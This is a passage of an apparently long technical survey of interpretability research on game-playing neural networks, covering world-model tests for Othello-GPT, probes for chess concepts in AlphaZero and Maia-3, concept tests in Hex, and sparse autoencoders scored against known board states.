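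Their other detector, which needs no labelled violations, measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, because illegal moves tend to produce shorter steps than usual. It scored a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 percent of the time, and about 75 percent of the time when they measured the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder. But a move that traps nothing also flips nothing, so the detector may be responding to the small change in the board rather than to the violation itself. Cao and colleagues did not test this by intervention.

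### Different routes to the same board

Rules like these could produce legal moves most of the time without together representing a consistent board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* without looking at activations. They examined which continuations a network accepts after a given history, counting a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1 percent.

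"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that checking only the next move can be very misleading. Its example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99 percent of states. Its mistakes show up only in longer continuations, once some columns have filled.

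Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be two states and $s_1$ and $s_2$ histories that lead to them. Let $L(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from a state, and $L^m(s)$ the set that the network accepts after a history. The boundary $B$ contains the shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $B^m$ contains the shortest ones that the network accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

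$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L^m(s_1)\setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap (L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2))|}{|B^m|}.$$

When two histories lead to different states, distinction recall is the share of real differences between the states that the network reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. When two histories lead to the same state, there are no real differences, so the pair scores 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both and 0 otherwise. Compression precision is the average of these pair scores.

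Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks and to transformers that they trained on turn-by-turn directions between Manhattan intersections:

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
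| Manhattan, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three Manhattan networks almost always produced a legal next turn, and linear probes identified the current intersection in 91 to 99 percent of cases. A network may still respond inconsistently to a state that a probe can identify accurately.

The Othello network trained on random games, in which researchers found the local rules, passed both tests. A network can therefore use local rules and still treat different move sequences that lead to the same board alike. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of this network's moves with other legal ones, at least 96 percent of its games remained legal at every replacement rate they tried. For the championship network, replacing 1 percent of moves at random reduced the share of fully legal games from 100 to 66 percent,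 and replacing 10 percent reduced it to 5 percent.

The compression score of zero may underrate the championship network. The moves leading to a position give clues about the players' skill, so a good predictor of human play should assign somewhat different probabilities to the next move depending on how the position was reached. A legal but poor move could then fall below the 1 percent threshold after one sequence and not after another. This does not explain the illegal moves that follow a replacement. Those might occur because there were far fewer championship games than random ones to learn from.

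### New tasks on the same board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network uses the state when it learns something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and looked at how each retrained network $\hat m_D$ labelled other move sequences. With $\phi(x)$ as the board that a sequence $x$ leads to, the two measures are

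$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB is high if sequences that lead to the same board get the same label, and D-IB is high if different boards often get different labels. The researchers rescaled both so that 0 means no information about the board and 1 means a perfect score.

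The top prediction of Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time, but the network scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not improved either score. The trained network's D-IB was lower for boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for boards with different ones (0.63). Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network tends to group boards by their legal next moves instead of distinguishing every board.

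The D-IB result has another possible explanation. Even if a network represents all 64 squares perfectly, each in its own direction, two boards that differ by one disc will have similar activations, and a network retrained on only 100 examples will often give them the same label. Boards that share their legal moves are probably more alike on average, so they should show this effect more strongly. The low R-IB score is harder to explain this way, because a network that relied only on the board would give the same answer for every sequence of moves that leads to it.

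Other results in the same paper favour the network. When the researchers trained it to identify which colour had more discs on the board, it reached 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer without Othello training. It must have learned something about the discs that was useful for more than predicting the next move.

The experiment on planetary orbits gave a more negative result. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

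$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. Next they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

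A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the network may have been unable to learn part of what the force formula requires. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the search then returned $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is also wrong. The network had learned to predict orbits accurately without learning a representation of force that it could easily reuse.

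### Weighing the local rules

Othello-GPT's local rules are weak evidence against a world model. Its eight parallel layers give it little capacity to replay a game, and a large set of local checks with later corrections may be close to the best such a network can do. Inconsistent behaviour would count against a world model, but consistency seems to depend more on the training data than on whether the rules are local. In both Othello and Manhattan, the networks trained on random sequences did best, although they also had far more data. The low R-IB score suggests that even a network trained on random games does not rely on the board alone when it learns a new task.

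Even very strong programs can have such failures. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program built on the same principles as AlphaZero, plays far better than any person. Researchers who trained an opponent to exploit it found that it misjudges groups that form a ring around enemy stones, and its evaluation often doesn't reflect the danger until the group is lost. Strong amateurs have beaten it with the same trick. The cause is uncertain. One hypothesis is that convolutional layers assess a group by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring this information returns to where it started and is counted twice. But a Go network built as a transformer had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

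## Human chess concepts inside networks, by layer, training stage and skill

The rules of chess are enough to work out the board and the legal moves. People developed further concepts, such as king safety, mobility and control of the centre, to judge positions they couldn't calculate to the end. AlphaZero learned without human games, so it can't have copied these concepts from people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for well over 100 of them at every layer of the network and at many points in its training.

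### Turning concepts into numbers

In this study, a concept is any function $c(\mathbf{z}^0)$ that turns the network's input $\mathbf{z}^0$ into a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. For harder ones, such as mobility, the researchers used Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. It scores a position by combining separate hand-written formulas for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and other terms. McGrath and colleagues also wrote 116 functions for more specific properties, such as forks, pins and pawn structures.

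For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000. Each of AlphaZero's 20 layers has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, so an ordinary regression could easily fit chance patterns in the training positions. To prevent this, the researchers penalised large weights. For the activations $\mathbf{z}^d$ after layer $d$, they chose $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise

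$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}^d_n + b - c(\mathbf{z}^0_n)\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1.$$

The last term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used the same kind of probe as in the earlier example of the knight on f3.

The score on the test positions is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2},$$

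where $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the share of correct answers $a$ to $2a - 1$, so that guessing also scores 0. They repeated the procedure for every layer and for saved copies of the network from a training run of one million steps. For each concept, this gives a grid of scores that shows where in the network, and when in training, a probe can read it.

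### What appeared early, late or poorly

In many cases the probes found very little at any layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose quickly from layer to layer and typically levelled off around layer 10. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe individual concepts in more detail in a longer preprint with the same title:

| Concept | Where and when a probe can read it |
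|---|---|
| Number of pieces on each side | Everywhere, including the raw input and the untrained network |
| Stockfish's total score | Rises from 16,000 steps and levels off at 128,000; $r^2$ above 0.75 after 10 layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Rises through the whole depth of the trained network |
| Threats, and the imbalance between the two sides' sets of pieces | Peak at an early layer of the trained network, then drop sharply |
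| Some pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on the bishop's colour | Low or near zero throughout |

The drop in later layers may occur because the network discards a concept after using it in an intermediate step, or because it converts the concept into a form that a linear probe can't read. In either case, a researcher who examined only the last layer would wrongly conclude that the network never computed the concept.

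The low scores for pawn concepts are also hard to interpret. There are more pawns than any other type of piece, so information about them is probably spread over more activations, but the penalty on the weights favors probes that use few. The preprint gives a similar example with queens. If a set of activations marks the square of any queen that can be captured, a sparse probe will give weight only to the squares where this happens often, and will score below 1 even though the network has all the information.

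McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. The researchers suggest that Stockfish's formulas can ignore an unfinished exchange because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to anticipate the capture.

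The levelling off after layer 10 also shows a limit of the method, since the chosen concepts don't reveal what the later layers compute. Those layers may be choosing the move, or they may be computing concepts that people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) tries to find such concepts.

### From concepts to evaluations and openings

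To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value head's output from the concepts alone, using

$$\hat v = \tanh(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + b).$$

When $\mathbf{c}$ contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights approached textbook piece values after 128,000 steps. When it contained Stockfish's evaluation terms instead, the weights for material and space were measurable after only 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became measurable after 8,000 steps, but grew substantially only after 32,000.

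Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, found a similar order using only games between versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results. The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to its better grasp of material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the main improvement in king safety. He also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term strategy, but a test with 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quieter ones showed only a small difference. The 64,000-step version was stronger than the 32,000-step version by 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quieter ones.

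AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those in recorded human games became more varied over the centuries. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how varied a choice is. The untrained network gives White's 20 possible first moves about equal probability, which corresponds to 4.32 bits. After one million training steps, this had fallen to 2.86 bits on average, about as varied as an equal choice among seven moves. In human games, the entropy was 0.33 bits for the period from 1400 to 1800, when nearly everyone started with the king's pawn, and had risen to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because the sample contains only 135 games from before 1800, and recorded games mostly show the shared habits of fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's history includes its weak early play.

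AlphaZero's opening preferences also differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5), two of four runs gave about 90 percent probability to the reply 3...Nf6, and the other two gave nearly as much to 3...a6. Many strong players consider these moves equally good. But the concept plots were very similar in a second training run. Chess itself seems to determine the concepts more strongly than it determines the choice between two good replies.

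### How a probe can mislead

Some concepts are easy to read from the input, so a high probe score alone doesn't show that the network learned them in training. The input determines every concept in the study, so a layer can't add information about a concept and can only make it easier for a linear probe to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore used both of the baselines introduced earlier, probes on the raw input and probes on a network with random weights. The score for the number of pieces on each side is high from the start, so it isn't evidence of learning, but many other concepts score higher in the trained network than in either baseline. Probes trained on random labels scored zero, so the probes weren't flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels.

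A probe may also detect something correlated with the concept, and in chess the most likely confound is material. A side with an extra queen usually has more mobility, more threats and a better total score, so a probe that detected only the material balance could do fairly well on all three. Testing on new positions doesn't solve this, because the correlation holds there too. Comparing with an untrained network isn't sufficient either, because the sparse probes could detect the *difference* in material only after training, so the score for material rises along with the scores for the concepts it might be mistaken for. A stricter control is to compare the probe with a regression on piece counts, or to test it only on positions with equal material.

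Even a concept that the network itself computes may have no effect on its moves. The value regression can't show whether it does, because it relates Stockfish's numbers to the network's output without using the activations in between. Researchers usually test this by intervening, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. Suppose Black can capture a white queen that is pinned to its king. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, so the edit changes two concepts at once. Researchers could change the activations instead, but this may produce a state that no real position would cause. McGrath and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

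### Probes and behaviour in Hex

*Evaluation beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compared probes with behaviour in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. All stones are alike and none leaves the board, so material can't confound the results as it can in chess.

Concepts in Hex are patterns with known consequences. For example, a bridge is two stones of the same colour that can be connected through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the stones are as good as connected. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the result, whoever fills it. The researchers tested nine such concepts in AlphaZero-style agents with networks of two to eight layers. They trained each probe on about 2,000 boards and used 100 other boards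 per concept to check whether the agent's moves used it.

These boards needed careful design because AlphaZero's training rewards a slow win as much as a quick one. In one position the agent could win immediately, but in most of 100 runs its search favoured a slower move that also won. An agent that can use a bridge may therefore delay doing so, so Lovering and colleagues built boards on which using the concept is the only way to win.

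The probes became more accurate as the agents became stronger. During training, the search used concepts before probes could read them from the network, which makes sense because the network learns to imitate the search. Concepts that matter for long-term plans were easiest to read in the middle layers, and those that matter near the end of the game were easiest to read in the last layers.

Probes for dead cells, and for a related pattern called captured cells, also improved during training, but the fully trained agents still made moves that could not affect the result in about a quarter of the tests. Behaviour therefore needs a separate test. Even these wasted moves don't prove that the network ignores the concepts, since a wasted move does no harm in a game that is already won.

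### Whether deep layers lose human concepts

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a more pessimistic result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025). They studied the 270-million-parameter transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, which receives the position and a candidate move as text. Their six concepts included control of the centre, open files and diagonals, and knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns can't drive the knight away). The labels came from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts had chosen to illustrate strategic ideas, so human judgement rather than a program decided the ground truth.

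Lomasov and colleagues trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. Probe accuracy was as high as 85 percent in the early layers and fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. They conclude that the deeper layers develop "alien" representations and that strong play conflicts with human-like concepts.

McGrath and colleagues found a similar decline for threats and suggested a simpler explanation, that a network may no longer need a concept once it has used it. The choice of token also matters, because the sparse probe, usually the most accurate of the three, reads only the token from which the network computes its answer. By layer 15 this token may contain little more than an evaluation of one move, while other tokens still carry information about outposts. A small neural network that read all the tokens also showed a decline, but it was the least accurate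 probe throughout, possibly because it had so few positions to learn from.

The high scores in early layers are also hard to interpret. Layer 2 is close to the raw input, and the main text reports no probes on the input or on a network with random weights, so training may have contributed little to the 85 percent score.

To test whether the network relies on memorised patterns, Lomasov and colleagues used Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in random order. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960 for all six concepts. The sparse probe's accuracy for knight outposts dropped from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. The paper describes the overall decline as 10 to 20 percent, but the drops in its results table range from about 1 to 12 percentage points, and most are below 10.

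Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as evidence of memorisation. But the test changes the kind of position for both the probe and the network. A probe may learn patterns that accompany outposts in ordinary chess, and then fail on Chess960 even if the network represents outposts equally well in both. Training the probe on Chess960 should help separate these explanations, but 240 positions are very few. For three of the six concepts, the sparse probe did even worse when trained on Chess960 than when trained on ordinary chess. Still, the network plays much worse in Chess960, so its representations probably depend on familiar positions to some extent.

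### Changing only the skill level

Networks at different stages of training have different weights. Maia-3 allows a cleaner comparison of skill levels because it takes the player's rating as an input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) kept the weights and positions fixed and raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100.

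Litman used a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers of 16 attention heads. The main test cases were forks, here moves that attack the enemy king and queen at once. The king has to respond to the check, so the queen is lost. Litman collected 500 forks for each of four pieces (pawn, bishop, knight and rook). For every fork, Litman ablated all 128 heads one at a time and measured how much the network's raw score for the move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total size of these changes in layer $\ell$, the causal centre of mass is

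$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{7} \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{7} m_\ell}.$$

Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for the other forks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces. These figures include only positions in which the fork was the network's top choice at every rating, which left 238 to 368 positions per piece. Litman shuffled the ratings within each position 1,000 times to test whether the shifts were due to chance, and the observed shifts were well outside the range this produced ($p < 0.001$). Nearly two thirds of the shift for knight forks occurred between 700 and 1200.

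The centre can get deeper even if no computation has moved. Suppose layers 2 and 6 each contribute one unit, so the centre is at 4. If layer 6's contribution grows to three units, the centre moves to 5, although layer 2 contributes as much as before. Litman found roughly this pattern. One head in layer 2 had a nearly constant effect on forks at all ratings. For knight forks, the effects of a head in layer 5 and another in layer 7 grew four- to eightfold, until together they made up 30 percent of the total. The layer 5 head's attention follows a knight's L-shaped moves.

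Part of the shift is not specific to forks, since blunders that leave a piece unprotected also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. These blunders became less probable as the rating rose, so the network's growing confidence in a move can't explain the effect. To isolate the role of the fork, Litman edited the boards so that the same knight move gave only a check or attacked only the queen. The shifts were then 0.40 and 0.34 layers, compared with 0.86 for the complete fork. Under the logit lens, which requires no ablation, the score for a fork also reached 75 percent of its final value at a later layer when the rating was higher.

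Litman notes a parallel with human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But puzzles with longer solutions did not show larger shifts, so there is no reason to equate an extra layer with an extra move of calculation. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for those in two and 0.12 for those in three.

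The study is a preprint by a single author, and its main results come from one network, although Litman reports that initial results for the smaller and larger versions are consistent with them. It depends on handwritten rules for finding forks, and it measures attention heads but not MLPs. Removing heads one at a time can also underestimate a head's importance when another head duplicates its function. Maia-3 predicts what people of a given rating would play, so its deeper computation may be specific to imitating strong players. A network trained only to win might find forks differently.

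## Sparse features scored against the known board

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features without labels, so it is hard to tell what they have missed. In a board game, a program can list some of the properties an SAE should find, and Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs against such a list.

### Separating mixed properties

Chess-GPT represents each token with 512 numbers, but there are 768 ways to place one piece on one square, so the network can't give each placement its own number. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks handle this by storing properties as overlapping directions. This works as long as few of the properties hold at once, and a chess position never has more than 32 pieces. Because the directions overlap, any single activation responds to a mixture of unrelated properties.

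An SAE tries to undo the mixing in two steps. Its encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a coefficient for each feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_d.$$

Because of the ReLU, each feature is either off or has a positive activation. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the SAEs of Karvonen and colleagues had 4,096 or 8,192 of them. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty on large coefficients by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions.

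A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose a network stores three properties in two dimensions, as directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart, so that $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2+\mathbf{d}_3=0$. If only the first property holds, then $\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{d}_1$, but for any $c \ge 0$ it is also true that

$$\mathbf{x} = (1+c)\,\mathbf{d}_1 + c\,\mathbf{d}_2 + c\,\mathbf{d}_3.$$

All these sums reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly. Their coefficients add up to $1+3c$, so the penalty is smallest at $c=0$, where only the correct feature is on. If all three properties hold, the directions cancel out and no method can recover them.

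However, the penalty sometimes favours combinations over single properties. Suppose a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 have perpendicular directions. When both pieces are present, two separate features need coefficients of 1 each, for a total of 2. One feature that points halfway between the two directions needs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the pieces often appear together, the SAE can lower its loss by learning the pair. Karvonen and colleagues found many features for such combinations, and give this pair as an example.

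### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for each game on activations after the sixth layer of Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT. Their list of board properties for Othello has 128 entries, one for each combination of square and owner. The chess list has the 768 piece placements and 140 strategic properties, such as whether there is a pin and whether the player to move can legally move to a given square.

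To compare a feature with a property, they count the feature as on when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its largest value. They try $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$. Precision is the share of positions with the feature on in which the property holds. Recall is the share of positions with the property in which the feature is on. The two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

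Coverage takes the best single feature for each property $g$ in the list $\mathcal{G}$ and averages the results:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\max_{i} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g),$$

where $\phi_{i,t}$ is feature $i$ as a yes-or-no classifier at threshold $t$. A score of 1 means that every property has a feature that matches it perfectly.

Board reconstruction can use several features to predict the same property. In 1,000 games, the researchers find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. In 1,000 other games, they predict that a piece is on a square whenever any of the features for that placement is active. They then calculate $F_1$ for each predicted board and average over all boards.

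Suppose a sample has 400 positions with a knight on f3, and a feature fires on 200 positions, 190 of which have that knight. Its precision is 190/200 = 0.95 and its recall is 190/400 = 0.475, so its $F_1$ is about 0.63. The feature is precise enough for board reconstruction, but if no other feature does better, the knight adds only 0.63 to the coverage average. Now suppose a second feature fires on 200 different positions and is also right 190 times. Together the two features find 380 of the 400 knights with a precision of 0.95, so their combined $F_1$ is 0.95. The knight's coverage score stays at 0.63 because coverage only counts the best single feature.

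### How much of the board the features recover

The best scores for piece placement show the same gap:

| Score | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs recovered most of the board without labels, but largely through features that match a placement only some of the time. An appendix to the same paper gives lower chess scores, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, with no explanation for the difference.

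The score depends heavily on how features are counted. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier report that SAEs find only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. The SAEs scored by reconstruction were different, but reconstruction is also an easier test, because it pools features that are each incomplete.

Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces that were still on their starting squares because most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so the length of the text alone is enough to predict much of the board. An SAE on the first layer, which has very little information about the board, scored 0.01 for reconstruction with these pieces left out and 0.52 with them included.

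The strategic properties need the same caution:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant (a pawn capture that is legal for only one move) is available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
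| There is a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The score of 0.96 for having a queen is only slightly higher than the 0.93 that random weights give. Common properties are easy to match. If a property holds in a share $q$ of positions, a feature that is always on has an $F_1$ of $2q/(1+q)$, which is 0.52 when $q$ is 35 percent. The perfect score for check may also have a simple cause, since the written record of a game marks each check with a plus sign. The en passant result is more convincing because nothing in the text marks that the capture is available.

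### Testing new kinds of SAE

Before the coverage and board reconstruction scores existed, researchers mostly compared SAEs by the average number of active features and by how well the network still predicts when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. The SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features were equally good by these older measures, but the larger ones recovered more of the board, as measured by coverage and board reconstruction.

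The researchers used the new scores to test a training method of their own, *p*-annealing. The standard penalty adds up the coefficients, so it shrinks even those of features that belong in the reconstruction. It also can't distinguish one coefficient of 2 from four coefficients of 0.5, because both add up to 2. *P*-annealing replaces it with

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^{p_s},$$

where $p_s$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 during training. At 0.2, the single coefficient costs about 1.15 and the four small ones cost 3.48 together, so the penalty now strongly favours using fewer features. Training that starts with a low $p$ tends to get stuck in poor solutions, which is why the method lowers it gradually. It also adjusts $\lambda_s$ at each step to keep the overall strength of the penalty roughly constant.

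*P*-annealing gave better coverage than the standard penalty. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is, gave comparable coverage but need 50 percent more computation per run.

These differences have not held up well in later comparisons. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared standard, *p*-annealed, gated and two newer kinds of SAE on Chess-GPT, and found their best scores fairly similar. The board scores clearly separate a trained network from a random one and an SAE from a linear probe, but they may be too coarse to rank good SAEs. The choice of SAE can still matter for a specific task. Cao and colleagues used eight kinds to detect illegal moves. Only some did better than the raw activations, and gated SAEs did best.

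Other researchers have adopted the approach. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) reuses the chess properties and the coverage formula. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trains SAEs on Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3, and keeps the version whose features best match 93 labelled chess concepts, because accurate reconstruction alone doesn't show whether an SAE has captured chess structure.

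### Tracing features through Othello networks

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced how a small Othello network, with six layers and 128 numbers per token, computes its features. They trained a separate dictionary on the output of every attention layer and every MLP, so each feature represents something one component adds to the residual stream. Many early features identify the current move, sometimes together with its effect, such as "current move at a-4 flipping the piece above". Features in the middle layers describe the board state.

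Because the residual stream is a sum, He and colleagues can split the input to a later feature into contributions from earlier ones. For attention, this only requires holding the attention weights fixed and treating a normalisation step as linear. An MLP needs a further approximation because its activation function is not linear. Functions of this kind have the form $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ acts as a gate. The researchers fix the gate at its value for the current input. An earlier feature with coefficient $c_k$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_k$ then contributes

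$$\mathbf{w}^\top W_{\text{out}}\big[(W_{\text{in}}\,c_k\mathbf{d}_k)\odot\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})\big]$$

to a later feature with encoder weights $\mathbf{w}$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry.

This method avoids the many separate runs that activation patching requires, and it never puts the network into an unnatural state. But a feature's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +3 from feature A and −2 from feature B. Its output is 1, and the method assigns +3 to A. Removing A would make the input −2 and the output 0, so the output would fall by only 1. An intervention is still necessary to find out what the network would do without a feature.

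*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) uses sparse dictionaries and interventions to study a six-layer network trained on random games of 6-by-6 Othello. At each layer, Zhang trained an SAE for the residual stream and a transcoder for the MLP, each with 8,192 features. Replacing the original activations with the output of any one of these lowered the accuracy of legal-move predictions by at most 0.33 percentage points from 99.62 percent.

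To find out what the features respond to, Zhang fitted decision trees to them, as Singh and colleagues did for neurons. The trees could use about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the board and the game so far. Trees matched 58.1 percent of transcoder features with an $F_1$ above 0.99 in the first layer, but only 1.8 percent in the last. For SAE features, the share fell from 35.8 to 6.8 percent. Many features in the early layers record simple facts, such as that nobody has yet played on a certain square. Zhang fitted the trees to samples balanced between positions with the feature on and off. If a feature is rare, precision on such samples can be much higher than in real games.

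Zhang also changed individual features during a game. In the first layer, one feature marked square 32 as the latest move and another marked square 18. Swapping their values after a move on square 32 lowered the probability of moves that were legal only after that move from 12.7 to 0.2 percent, and raised the probability of the move that would have been legal only after a move on square 18 from 0.05 to 14.1 percent. The network responded as if the other move had been played, so it uses these features. But Zhang ran all six main experiments on a single game, and some edits worked only at certain layers. Switching off features for an opponent's disc had a clear effect in layer 4 and almost none in layers 2 and 3.

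Zhang's SAE training rewarded correct predictions and few active features, but not accurate reconstruction of the network's activations. The SAE could therefore preserve the predictions while representing the position differently from the original network. This means the almost perfect predictions don't establish Zhang's claim that any features without a clear meaning must reflect the network's own representations and not a badly trained SAE.

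### Features with a location on the board

Maia-3 has one token per square, so each feature activation is tied to a particular square. In the transcoder that Monroe and colleagues trained on an earlier version, the features for forks and pins are most active on the squares involved. Features in the first of the transcoder's two layers also help reproduce the second layer's MLP output, so a single feature can represent a computation that spans both layers. The reconstruction error was 1.6 percent.

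Monroe and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.90. If this is the share of features that are off, about 800 of the 8,192 are on for each square. In Zhang's network, an average of 10 to 45 features are on for a whole position in every layer but the last. People annotate the strongest activations, and weaker ones may be harder to explain. A coverage score for forks and pins would help, since a program can label both.

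The attention patterns are easier to measure. Monroe and colleagues examined separately the usual query-key match and the correction that Chessformer adds to it, which they call the geometric attention bias. They computed both parts of Maia-3's attention scores for 30,000 positions from Lichess games. For each part, they measured how similarly a given square attends to the board in different positions, and how similarly different squares attend to it within one position:

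| Average correlation | Geometric bias | Query-key match |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

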